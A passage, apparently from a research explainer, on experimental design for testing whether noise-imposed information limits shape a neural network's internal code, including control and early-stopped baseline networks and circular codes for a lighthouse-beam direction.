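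Researchers can limit the bits in a network's memory by adding noise to it. If the variance of a unit's signal is at most 15 times that of Gaussian noise, the unit can carry at most ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, and ten such units can carry at most 20. Researchers can also penalize information, as InfoBot does with information about the goal.

Testing whether an informational limit shapes a network's internal structure requires a control network trained without the noise or penalty that imposes the limit, but with the same data, width and training procedure. If a structure appears equally in both networks, it comes from the objective, the architecture or the training. A structure that strengthens steadily as the limit tightens is evidence that the limit helps produce it.

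A limited network will usually also predict less well, and poor prediction may go with a simpler code, as it did early in the training of the transformers. The limited network therefore also needs to be compared with an unlimited one whose training was stopped when its errors were equally large. If both codes have the same structure, the limit has had no effect beyond the loss of accuracy.

Noise might also favour a particular geometry for the code, whereas a count of bits does not. Suppose noise sometimes replaces the code for one direction of the lighthouse beam with a nearby code. The counter is then off by one step if neighbouring directions have neighbouring codes, but it may end up on the opposite side of the circle if the codes are arbitrary. A noisy memory therefore does better with a circular code when small errors matter less than large ones. Comparing networks with and without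 noise would show whether training finds such a code.
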